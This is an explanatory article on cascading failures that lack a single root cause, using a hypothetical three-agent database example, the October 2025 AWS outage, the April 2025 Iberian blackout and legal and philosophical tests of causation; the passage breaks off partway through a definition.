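# Cascading Failures Without a Single Root Cause, and How Investigators Reconstruct Them

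## What are cascading failures and root causes?

In a cascading failure, one component's action or breakdown changes the conditions for other components, whose responses then spread or enlarge the harm. Such failures have occurred in power grids, financial markets and cloud computing services. A component is any part of a system that acts, whether a program, a machine, a person, an organisation or an AI agent. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result.

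Most cascades in computing involve overload. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers who run large services, gives a simple example. Two clusters of servers share a service's traffic, and one handles 1,000 requests per second. When the other fails, its traffic moves to the surviving cluster, which now receives 1,200. The servers there cannot keep up, so they crash or miss deadlines, and the cluster handles well under 1,000. A load balancer (the program that divides requests among servers) may then send the excess to other clusters and overload those too. Google uses the term "cascading failure" only for failures that grow through positive feedback, where each loss of capacity makes the next more likely. The wider definition also includes a failure that passes from component to component once and then stops.

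The trigger is the event that starts a failure, and it may differ from whatever makes the failure spread or last. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines outages that continued after the trigger had gone. Some triggers raise the load on a system and others cut its capacity. In one example from the paper, a database can handle 300 requests per second, but it can support 3,000 with a cache that stores ready answers and deals with 90% of requests. If the cache fails, the database may face ten times the load it can handle. Programs often resend requests that have failed, and these retries kept the system overloaded in more than half of the public incidents that Huang and colleagues collected. The overload can continue even after the load drops below its original level. In an illustration from Google, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests per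 second starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because only a fraction of the servers are up at any moment. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

In traditional analysis, the root cause is the one underlying fault whose removal would have prevented the failure and would keep it from recurring. A contributing factor is any condition or action that helped to produce the failure; it need not be the only or the deepest one. Engineers do not always agree on what to call the root cause. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), identify the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of these persistent outages because many different triggers can lead to the same state.

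### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines reliability as the probability that something behaves as specified, over time and under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

Reliability and safety are different properties, and a system can have one without the other. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop the car in that distance. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. An operator who averts an accident by departing from the written procedure behaves unreliably but safely. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. For example,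 a stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

An engineer can learn a good deal about a valve's reliability by testing it, but safety is a property of the whole plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that safety depends on how the valve interacts with everything around it. The same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

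An action is locally correct if it follows the component's own specification, given what the component could observe at the time. This is a low standard, because the specification itself may be poor. Google engineers writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, warn that a design can meet its requirements flawlessly even when the requirements that safety depends on are wrong or missing. It is reasonable to say that the fault was then in writing bad requirements, but this moves the search from the components to the people who put them together.

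Google's *Managing Load* illustrates this in software with a fictional online dress shop. The shop runs in three regions, and its load balancer estimates how full each region is from the processor time that a request uses there. Earlier in the week, the engineers had added load shedding, which makes a busy server reject new requests with an error message. On a day of heavy traffic, region A reaches the shedding threshold slightly before the others. Rejecting a request takes very little processor time, so region A now appears more efficient, and the load balancer sends it more traffic. The traffic settles at 400 requests per second in region A and 40 in each of the other two, and most of the customers sent to region A get errors. Load shedding protected the servers and the load balancer evened out the estimated load across regions, as designed, but no engineer had examined how the two would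 work together.

### Traditional root-cause analysis

Root-cause analysis is the established way to find out why something went wrong. Electropedia's *root cause analysis* (2015), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a systematic search for the cause of a fault, failure or undesired event, so that it can be removed through changes to design, process or procedure. Investigators usually start with the final event. In a procedure for investigating its own accidents, NASA (2000) told investigators to construct a timeline from the last event of the mishap and then determine its "dominant and contributing root causes". A draft of this procedure, quoted by Leveson, defined the root cause as the first action or omission along the chain of events that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled.

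The simplest model of an accident is a chain of events. Moisture reaches the wall of a pressurised tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures, and flying fragments injure people. Engineers could break the chain at any link with a coating against moisture, a thicker wall, lower pressure as the tank ages, or a mesh screen to catch the fragments.

The "five whys" method traces a chain of causes by asking "why?" repeatedly, traditionally about five times. For example, a machine stops because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing ran short of oil and overloaded the machine. The bearing ran short of oil because the pump was weak, the pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because nobody had fitted a filter to keep metal scrap out. Fitting a filter prevents the whole sequence from recurring, whereas replacing the fuse would only get the machine running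 for a while.

A fault tree starts from the loss and branches down to its possible causes. Under "the tank ruptures", an analyst might list "pressure above the limit" and "wall weaker than designed", joined by "or" because either is enough. Under "pressure above the limit", the analyst might list "the regulator sticks" and "the relief valve jams", joined by "and" because both must happen. Dulac and colleagues describe such trees as a shorthand for several chains of events at once.

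In their traditional form, all of these methods are based on the assumption that something broke or somebody made an error, and that an investigator can find it by working backwards. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) finds this assumption in the standard tools of safety engineering, most of which are 50 to 70 years old. These tools treat accidents as the result of component failures, including human errors, or of changes in operating conditions that lead to such failures.

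For many accidents the assumption is true and the methods work well. Suppose a steel bracket snaps. The broken surface shows that a crack had been growing for months from a badly drilled hole, and investigators find that the drilling guide at the factory is worn. The factory replaces the guide, inspectors check the other brackets from the same batch, and the problem largely goes away. Dulac and colleagues criticize the event-chain model but accept that it served the fairly simple electromechanical systems of its time. Good practice also includes looking for the causes behind a part's failure. Space Grant's training slides, *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, warn against stopping once the failed part and the immediate reason for its failure are known, because the underlying causes may go on to produce similar mishaps. Investigators can stop too early even when the crack they find is real. After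 a DC-10 airliner crashed at Chicago in 1979, US investigators blamed a crack from maintenance work and, as Leveson recounts, left out a design error in the wing.

Some investigators look for several causes rather than one broken part. IEC's *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), the international standard, uses the plural "root causes" and covers techniques ranging from fault trees to STAMP, Leveson's own method, which does not assume that any component failed. NASA's investigators found three root causes for the troubles of Boeing's Starliner capsule, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Still, Dulac and colleagues observed that organisations often settle on a single root cause, usually a mechanical failure or a human error.

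### An example with three software agents

In May 2026, Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, published a short hypothetical scenario in which there is no such part. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a database slows down at 2:17 in the morning. One agent doubles its capacity, another detects too much capacity and starts consolidating, and a third routes more traffic through the database. By 2:19 the database is down, and engineers need three days to work out why. Cisco has a commercial interest in this risk because it markets agents that repair networks (Cisco, 2026). The example below, also invented, gives Vaccaro's three agents exact rules and numbers so that a reader can check each step.

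A database tier, the layer of a service that stores its data, has four instances, or identical running copies. Each can serve 1,000 requests per second, and the total load is 2,800 requests per second. Three agents manage the tier, and all three read its capacity from the same list of instances. A new instance appears on the list immediately but needs five minutes before it can serve requests.

- The performance agent doubles the tier when use reaches 70%.
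- The cost agent removes the oldest instance when listed use is below 50%, and acts at most once in ten minutes.
- The routing agent may send the tier extra traffic until it reaches 95% of listed capacity.

The delay is realistic. Netflix engineers wrote in the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk that automatic scaling takes a few minutes to have an effect. According to Netflix figures shown at SREcon (2025), recovery from a tenfold jump in load took 8 to 15 minutes before tuning and 3 to 4 minutes after it. It is also realistic for software to count machines that are not yet working. According to Google, automatic scaling normally averages use over all instances, whatever their state.

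At minute 0, the load of 2,800 is exactly 70% of the tier's capacity of 4,000, so the performance agent orders four more instances. The list now shows eight, but only the original four are serving.

At minute 1, the cost agent divides 2,800 by the listed 8,000 and gets 35%. That is below its 50% threshold, so it removes the oldest instance, which must be one of the four that serve.

At minute 2, the routing agent finds seven instances on the list, with a combined capacity of 7,000 requests per second. Its rule allows a load of up to 6,650 on the tier, so it sends the 800 requests per second it has to place, which brings the tier's load to 3,600.

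| Time | Listed instances | Serving instances | Load (requests per second) | Use of listed capacity | Use of serving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before minute 0 | 4 | 4 | 2,800 | 70% | 70% |
| Minute 0 | 8 | 4 | 2,800 | 35% | 70% |
| Minute 1 | 7 | 3 | 2,800 | 40% | 93% |
| Minute 2 | 7 | 3 | 3,600 | 51% | 120% |
| Minute 5 | 7 | 7 | 3,600 | 51% | 51% |

Three serving instances with a combined capacity of 3,000 requests per second now face 3,600. The shortfall of 600 per second lasts 180 seconds, from minute 2 until the new instances begin to serve at minute 5, so 600 × 180 = 108,000 requests go unserved. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the three instances keep working at full speed and that nobody retries a failed request. With retries, the overload might last beyond minute 5.

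None of the agents would have done any harm alone. If only the performance agent acted, four instances would carry 2,800 requests per second until four more joined them. If only the cost agent acted, it would do nothing, because listed use would stay at 70% without the new order. Even if it removed an instance, the remaining three could carry the 2,800. If only the routing agent acted, it would find a listed capacity of 4,000 and a limit of 3,800, and send its 800 requests per second. The four working instances could serve the resulting 3,600.

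The trigger was the load reaching 70% of capacity, which is an ordinary event and harmless in itself. The root cause is harder to identify. An investigator who works backwards from the lost requests comes to the routing agent, then the cost agent, then the performance agent, and finds that each followed its rule correctly given the figures it had.

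## Can a system fail while its parts do what they were designed to do?

Real components have longer and vaguer specifications than the agents in the three-agent example, and some leave no record of what they did. In two large failures in 2025, one in cloud computing and one in electricity, much of the harm came from components responding normally to conditions that other components had created, as in the example. Both cases are less clear-cut than the example because investigators also found faults.

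### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. Late on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service failed in the Northern Virginia region, and other services there kept failing until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence in Pacific time.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The service has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates as machines are added and removed. A component called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically produces a plan for which ones should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor then changes the records to match the plan. Three Enactors run independently, each in a separate group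 of data centres, so that losing one does not stop the updates.

An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints, the named addresses where programs reach the service. It retries any endpoint that another Enactor is busy with until it succeeds. The job is normally quick, so the plan is still new when the Enactor finishes.

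That night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints, while the Planner went on producing plans. Suppose that the slow Enactor was applying plan 100 and the Planner had reached plan 150 (the numbers are invented). Events then ran as follows:

1. Another Enactor picked up plan 150 and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
2. Having finished, it started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
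3. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age long before, when plan 100 was still newer than the plan in use.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was many generations old.

The endpoint now had no addresses. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. From 11:48 pm, every new connection through that endpoint failed.

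Each step followed a sensible rule. Retrying handles conflicts when two Enactors try to update the same endpoint at once, and deleting old plans prevents clutter. Together, the rules were safe only if each Enactor finished its list well before its plan went out of date, and nothing in the software enforced that condition. A single Enactor, however slow, would never have overwritten a newer plan, because no other Enactor would have applied one.

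Still, this was a software defect. AWS attributes the outage to a latent race condition, a flaw that makes the result depend on the order in which simultaneous actions finish. It calls this the root cause, though that label is open to dispute. The remedy also looks fairly ordinary. An Enactor could check the plan's age again at each endpoint, or the clean-up could skip any plan in use.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored all the records by 2:25 am. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 am. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, so nearly 12 of its 14½ hours came after the repair.

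The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program that manages Amazon's physical machines keeps a time-limited record, called a lease, that each machine is under its control. It renews the lease every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage these checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

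When DynamoDB came back, the manager began to renew leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue, so the overload sustained itself. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every physical machine in the region had a lease.

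New virtual servers also need network settings before they can communicate. The program that distributes those settings now had its own backlog, and by 6:21 am it was falling behind, so servers started but could not communicate. By 10:36 am the program was distributing settings at normal speed again, and EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 pm.

This delay affected Amazon's network load balancers. A checking system tests the machines behind each load balancer and withdraws any that fail. It had begun to use new servers before their network settings arrived, much as the routing agent in the three-agent example counts instances that cannot yet serve. Healthy machines failed one check and passed the next, so they kept leaving and rejoining the service. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the slowdown triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that moves traffic away from a troubled group of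 data centres. This removed capacity that some customers needed. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 am, and the healthy machines returned to service.

The customer support site had a similar but smaller problem. It moved to another region, as designed, and it could bypass the subsystem that holds account data if that subsystem failed to respond. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 am.

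These later stages come closer than the DNS fault to a case of correct parts combining badly. AWS reports no coding error in the lease manager or the load balancers' health checks. It promised to add tests of the lease manager's recovery, limit how much capacity a load balancer can withdraw, and limit the work sent to the network-settings program based on the length of its queue. The two limits change what the load balancers and the network-settings program should do, which suggests that their earlier specifications were incomplete.

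### How common are such failures?

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) is one attempt to count such failures. It defines a cross-system interaction failure as one that arises between independent systems, neither of which is buggy by its own specification. The definition excludes cases in which one system goes down and another cannot cope without it. All of the paper's cases predate the 2025 outages, so its figures are now a historical baseline.

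The researchers collected 20 recent public incident reports each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 of AWS's published incident summaries. They classified 11 of the 55 incidents (20%) as cross-system interaction failures. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. In one, Google had removed a monitor from the system that handles user identities, and the monitor then reported the system's resource use as zero. A separate program that sets quotas treated the zero as the expected load and cut the system's resources. The outage spread to YouTube and Gmail.

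The 20% is a rough figure. Public reports are often short, and Tang and colleagues write that they used their "best judgment" to classify them. Only four of the 11 reports mentioned a code fix related to the interaction. If the researchers misjudged three cases in the same direction, the true share would be about 15% or 25%. Cloud companies also tend to report only their most severe incidents, so the figure may not hold for the many smaller failures they never publish.

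For more detail, the researchers studied seven open-source programs that organisations often run together. They found 1,428 resolved issues of at least major severity whose title or summary named two or more of the programs, and randomly selected 360. Two people classified each issue independently, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements. They identified 120 of the issues, a third of the sample, as cross-system interaction failures. That proportion applies only to issues that mentioned more than one program.

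One of the 120 involved Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates the containers (bundles of computing resources) that Flink's work runs in. Flink counts the containers it still needs and sends a request every 500 milliseconds. The count falls when YARN reports that it has allocated some. If the job is large, YARN needs more than 500 milliseconds to allocate the containers, so the count is still high when the next request is due. Flink then requests everything that is pending plus another batch. In the researchers' diagram, the running total goes from 1 to 1 + 2 to 1 + 2 + 3 and eventually passes 4,000, which overloads YARN.

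YARN was processing the requests it received, and Flink was repeating requests that YARN had not yet met. Flink's code depended on an answer within half a second, but YARN did not guarantee one. In May 2019, the developers made the 500-millisecond interval adjustable. In November they had Flink withdraw its pending requests sooner, and 12 days later they changed how it starts containers so that it no longer waits for each call to finish.

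Flink was not necessarily at fault just because its developers made the repair. Tang and colleagues found that in all but one of the 115 cases with a code fix, the developers changed the program that made the request. Those developers had more incentive to solve the problem, and changing the other program could have broken it for its other users. In another case, Spark, a data-processing program, rejected any file with a negative size, while the file system HDFS used a size of −1 to mark compressed data. Spark's developers solved this by accepting −1. HDFS still used −1, so any other program that reads those files could fail in the same way.

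Developers do not always regard such mismatches as bugs. The researchers tested Spark together with Hive, which stores data in tables, by writing data through one interface and reading it back through another. They found 15 discrepancies and reported 13. By the time of publication, developers had acknowledged nine but confirmed only two as bugs. They replied that users could resolve some of the others by changing settings.

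The open-source sample has its own gaps. Crashes are easier to notice than silent errors, and operators are unlikely to report their own capacity-planning mistakes to a program's developers. The sample contained no persistent overloads of the kind Huang and colleagues describe, although some of those would meet the definition. The definition also leaves out some similar failures. Amazon's DNS fault would probably not qualify, because the Enactors are copies of one component within a single system.

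### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated and published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The findings also appear in a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, titled *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

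The blackout began with voltage that was too high. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid, and power plants disconnect to protect themselves if it goes too far outside its normal range. Operators control it largely through reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-engineers. In an alternating-current grid, a coil such as a motor winding takes in energy to build a magnetic field and gives it back, twice in every cycle. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, at the opposite moments. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy, which on average does no useful work.

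By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. Consumption lowers the voltage nearby, and production raises it. Operators have to manage reactive power locally because sending it over long distances would create large differences in voltage.

A power line behaves like both a coil and a capacitor. Its capacitor effect stays roughly constant, but its coil effect grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the coil effect to a quarter. A lightly loaded line therefore tends to raise the voltage.

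Spain had several ways to hold the voltage down. Conventional power plants can adjust their reactive power continuously. Wind and solar plants can too if they have suitable controls, but in Spain they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. The grid operator also had shunt reactors, which are large coils that its staff connected and disconnected manually.

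About 70% of Spain's electricity that day came from wind and sun, mostly from plants in the south-west, where few conventional plants were available to control voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth. Operators damped them by reducing exports to France, reconnecting ten power lines and disconnecting some of the reactors, as the French and Spanish operators had agreed in a common protocol. These measures also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less current and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the Spanish limit of 435 kV.

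The grid collapsed 84 seconds later. The table combines the panel's figures with more detailed times from Bialek and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Size (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or cut output | 208 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Local grids draw more power, partly because rooftop panels switch off | about 317 |
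| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The link to Morocco and then the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
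| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts in about 21 seconds. Each plant that left the grid stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Portugal lost no plants until after 12:33:18, when the rising voltage reached it from Spain.

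Automatic load shedding, an emergency system built to cut off some customers when generation falls short, worked as designed in both countries. But the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them pushed the voltage even higher. Bialek adds that the grid would have collapsed even if operators had blocked the load shedding.

#### The tree of causes

The panel set out its explanation as a tree. In the simplified version from ENTSO-E, several branches lead to a fast rise in voltage:

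- Spain allowed its main grid to run close to the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.
- Conventional plants did not control the voltage effectively.
- Wind and solar plants did not respond to changes in voltage.
- Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff did not have time to connect the rest.
- The lines were lightly loaded after the operators had damped the oscillations, and became more so as local grids drew more power.
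- Plants that disconnected or reduced their output absorbed less reactive power.

The rise in voltage led to disconnections, which fed back into the last two branches. The panel concluded that there was "not a single root cause", and ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters the same, according to Euronews (2026). According to Power Magazine's interpretation of the report, none of the factors would have brought down the grid alone.

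The panel's simulations showed that a single improvement, larger reserves of reactive power, could still have prevented the cascade. They also showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This ruled out the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia.

Bialek, a power engineer, accepts that several factors interacted but also identifies an underlying cause. In his view, Spain concentrated on building renewable plants and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid. He supports this by comparing Spain with Portugal, where wind and solar plants above one megawatt help control voltage. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own.

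#### Who followed the rules?

Some of the important actions in the blackout complied with the rules, and others did not.

| Component | Action | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operators | Damped the oscillations, which raised the voltage | Yes, they followed the common protocol |
| Wind and solar plants | Absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to output | Yes, Spanish rules prescribed this |
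| Conventional plants | Gave less voltage support than planned | Some did not |
| Overvoltage protection at plants | Disconnected the plants | Some did not; often unknown |
| Automatic load shedding | Cut off customers | Yes |

Spanish rules required a conventional plant's reactive power to match the operator's reference value at least 75% of the time. Several large generators fell short, although ENTSO-E leaves open whether any had an exemption. The rule did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that missed the target paid no penalty. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) suggests that the shortfall may have been critical.

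Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, was relying on these plants. Its daily calculations always assumed that every generator would meet its obligations (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Its control room had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount that generators supplied, according to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings. The calculations were reasonable under that assumption, but the operator had no quick way to find out that the assumption was false.

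Protection settings are harder to judge. Rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and the panel found that some had set their equipment to disconnect at lower voltages. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems. That does not prove a breach, because the device that disconnected it measured voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side, where a separate limit applies. The reading at the first of the two Badajoz substations was 435.4 kV, just above the 435 kV limit, but the loss of the plants may already have affected it.

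The panel could not establish a cause for most of the disconnections between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18. According to passages of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), some facility owners had no fault recordings to provide, and some clocks were too poorly synchronised to show the exact order of events. Paul McArdle, who wrote the article, wonders how complete the tree of causes can be with so much data missing.

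The panel left liability to national authorities. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened more than 60 cases against electricity companies, many of them over earlier breaches rather than the blackout. By December 2026 it had drafted the first proposed fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Companies can still contest the fines, and the regulator stresses that a case against a company does not necessarily mean it was directly responsible for the blackout.

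The rules were also in dispute. The regulator took almost five years to approve a procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage. Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that companies' objections had caused the delay, according to El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). He also argued that the existing rules were clear and that companies had to follow them. The panel's evidence only partly supports him. Full compliance would have protected the grid better, but under those rules most of that day's generation would still have been unable to respond to voltage.

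### What "every part worked" can mean

Some failures that begin with an unexpected input also involve an ordinary software fault. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that its outage of 18 November 2025 began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file sent to every machine in its network (Cloudflare, 2025). The program that received the file had a limit of 200 entries, and it crashed because it did not handle the error when the file exceeded that limit.

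"Every part worked" can mean just that no equipment broke. Amazon's running servers, for instance, stayed healthy throughout its outage. The claim is weak because software and people can do the wrong thing even when no equipment breaks.

It can also mean that every action was locally correct, as in the three-agent example. Flink and YARN come close to this, as do several stages of the two large failures, such as the load shedding in Spain and Amazon's removal of servers that had failed health checks. Neither large failure fits this description throughout, because Amazon's software contained a race condition and some Spanish generators departed from their requirements.

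Even for a single component, the answer may depend on how one states its specification. The slow Enactor did its job if that job was to check a plan's age once and then apply the plan, but it failed if the job was never to replace a newer plan with an older one. AWS describes the check as ensuring that the plan is newer, which suggests that the code did not do what its designers intended. The three-agent example avoids this difficulty only because its rules are complete by stipulation.

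The answer also depends on what counts as one component. Each Enactor followed its procedure, but the DNS management system they belonged to was defective because it erased a record it was meant to maintain. A Spanish solar plant could likewise comply with every rule while the rules together left the grid with too little voltage control. If the system includes the people who write the specifications, an investigator will nearly always find something that did not work. Anyone who claims that every part worked should therefore say which parts they mean and by which specifications.

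A system's parts can all work as designed even when the design is flawed and the problem was foreseeable. Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules, according to UKERC. Investigators may also find no breach without being able to confirm that every part worked as designed. Where a Spanish plant had no fault recording, they could not tell whether its protection had acted correctly or too early.

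## Why can no single action be called the root cause?

The three-agent example has complete records and undisputed rules, so an investigator only has to determine the cause. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The table shows the state of the database at minute 2 if one agent takes no action during the incident while the others follow their rules.

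| Agent that takes no action | Serving capacity | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original example) | 3,000 | 3,600 | Overload |
| Performance agent | 4,000 | 3,600 | All requests served |
| Cost agent | 4,000 | 3,600 | All requests served |
| Routing agent | 3,000 | 2,800 | All requests served |

All three actions pass the test, but its result is only yes or no, so it can't be used to rank them. Some conditions also pass, because the database would have handled the load without the five-minute delay, or with a list that left out instances still starting up. The performance agent's order is also a cause of the recovery, because the instances it ordered ended the overload at minute 5.

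The investigator also has to decide what "without it" means. Suppose the performance agent skipped its order at minute 0 but stayed active. At minute 2 the routing agent would send its 800 requests per second, bringing use to 90%. The performance agent would then order four instances. The cost agent would find eight instances on the list at 45% use and remove one that was serving requests. If the agents kept acting a minute apart, the overload would start two minutes later than in the original failure and last a minute longer. Whether the order at minute 0 caused the failure depends on whether this later overload counts as the same failure.

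### When either action is enough

The but-for test has a more serious problem when causes duplicate each other. If there had been two routing agents instead of one, each sending 300 requests per second, the load would have risen from 2,800 to 3,400, above the serving capacity of 3,000. If only one of them had stayed idle, the load would have been 3,100, still too much. Neither agent therefore passes the test, even though the database would have served every request if both had stayed idle. The performance and cost agents still pass, because four serving instances could have carried 3,400.

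Lawyers know this problem from the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. It would be odd to say that neither fire contributed to the loss.

The but-for test can still work if the harm is described more exactly. With both routing agents active, the shortfall is 400 requests per second for 180 seconds, or 72,000 requests. With only one active, it is 100 per second, or 18,000. Each agent is therefore a but-for cause of the size of the loss. But removing either agent alone reduces the loss by 54,000 requests, and the two reductions add up to 108,000, more than the database lost. Dividing the loss between the agents requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

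### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to repair the test by looking at groups of conditions. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short circuit was an indispensable part of a group of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire.

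Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition of a result if the result occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. X stands for the rest of A's group, and Y for every other way of getting the result. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) uses "non-redundant" instead of "necessary" in the definition. Mackie makes a similar concession, since another condition might have been able to take A's place in the group.

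In the three-agent example, each agent's operation is an INUS condition. For the cost agent, X consists of the other two agents, the starting load, the delay and the way the list counts instances. Y covers unrelated ways to overload the database, such as a power cut that stops two of its four instances.

For A to have caused the result, Mackie usually also requires that no other sufficient group was present. The version with two routing agents fails this requirement because two sufficient groups were present that night, each containing a different routing agent. His account therefore counts neither routing agent as a cause, though it does count the performance and cost agents, which belong to both groups. Mackie gives a similar example in which a cricket team loses because its injured wicket-keeper cannot bat and his substitute drops a catch. Either would have lost the match, but the injury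 led to both.

The NESS test, from American legal scholarship, has no such requirement. It counts a condition as a cause if it was necessary to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. A set that includes the first routing agent, the performance agent and the cost agent, but not the second routing agent, is enough to overload the database. The first routing agent is necessary to that set, so it is a cause, and the second is a cause by the same reasoning. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* reports that Richard Wright proposed the test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on Mackie and on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's version. The but-for test still dominates in law, economics and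 philosophy, as Wright and Puppe (2024) complain in *Causation*.

NESS therefore gives a sensible answer where the but-for test gives none, but it makes the list of causes longer, with three agents in the original example and four in the altered one.

### Structural models and degrees of responsibility

A structural model describes a system with variables and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. For the three-agent example, let P be 1 if the performance agent orders instances and 0 if it does not. Let C be 1 if the cost agent removes an instance, and let R be the number of requests per second that the routing agent sends. The starting load of 2,800 comes from outside, and it makes P equal to 1. The other rules become:

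- C = 1 if 2,800 is less than half of 1,000 × (4 + 4P). Otherwise C = 0.
- R is the smaller of 800 and 950 × (4 + 4P − C) − 2,800. (The 950 is 95% of one instance's capacity.)
- The database fails if 2,800 + R is more than 1,000 × (4 − C).

To test an action, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting P to 0 makes C equal to 0, leaves R at 800, and gives a load of 3,600 on a capacity of 4,000. In the equations, the order did harm only because it both led the cost agent to remove a serving instance and raised the routing agent's limit. If the routing agent had based its limit on the three instances then serving, it would have sent only 50 requests per second.

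Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define causation in *Causes and Explanations*. Their definition, as Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate it, has three parts:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
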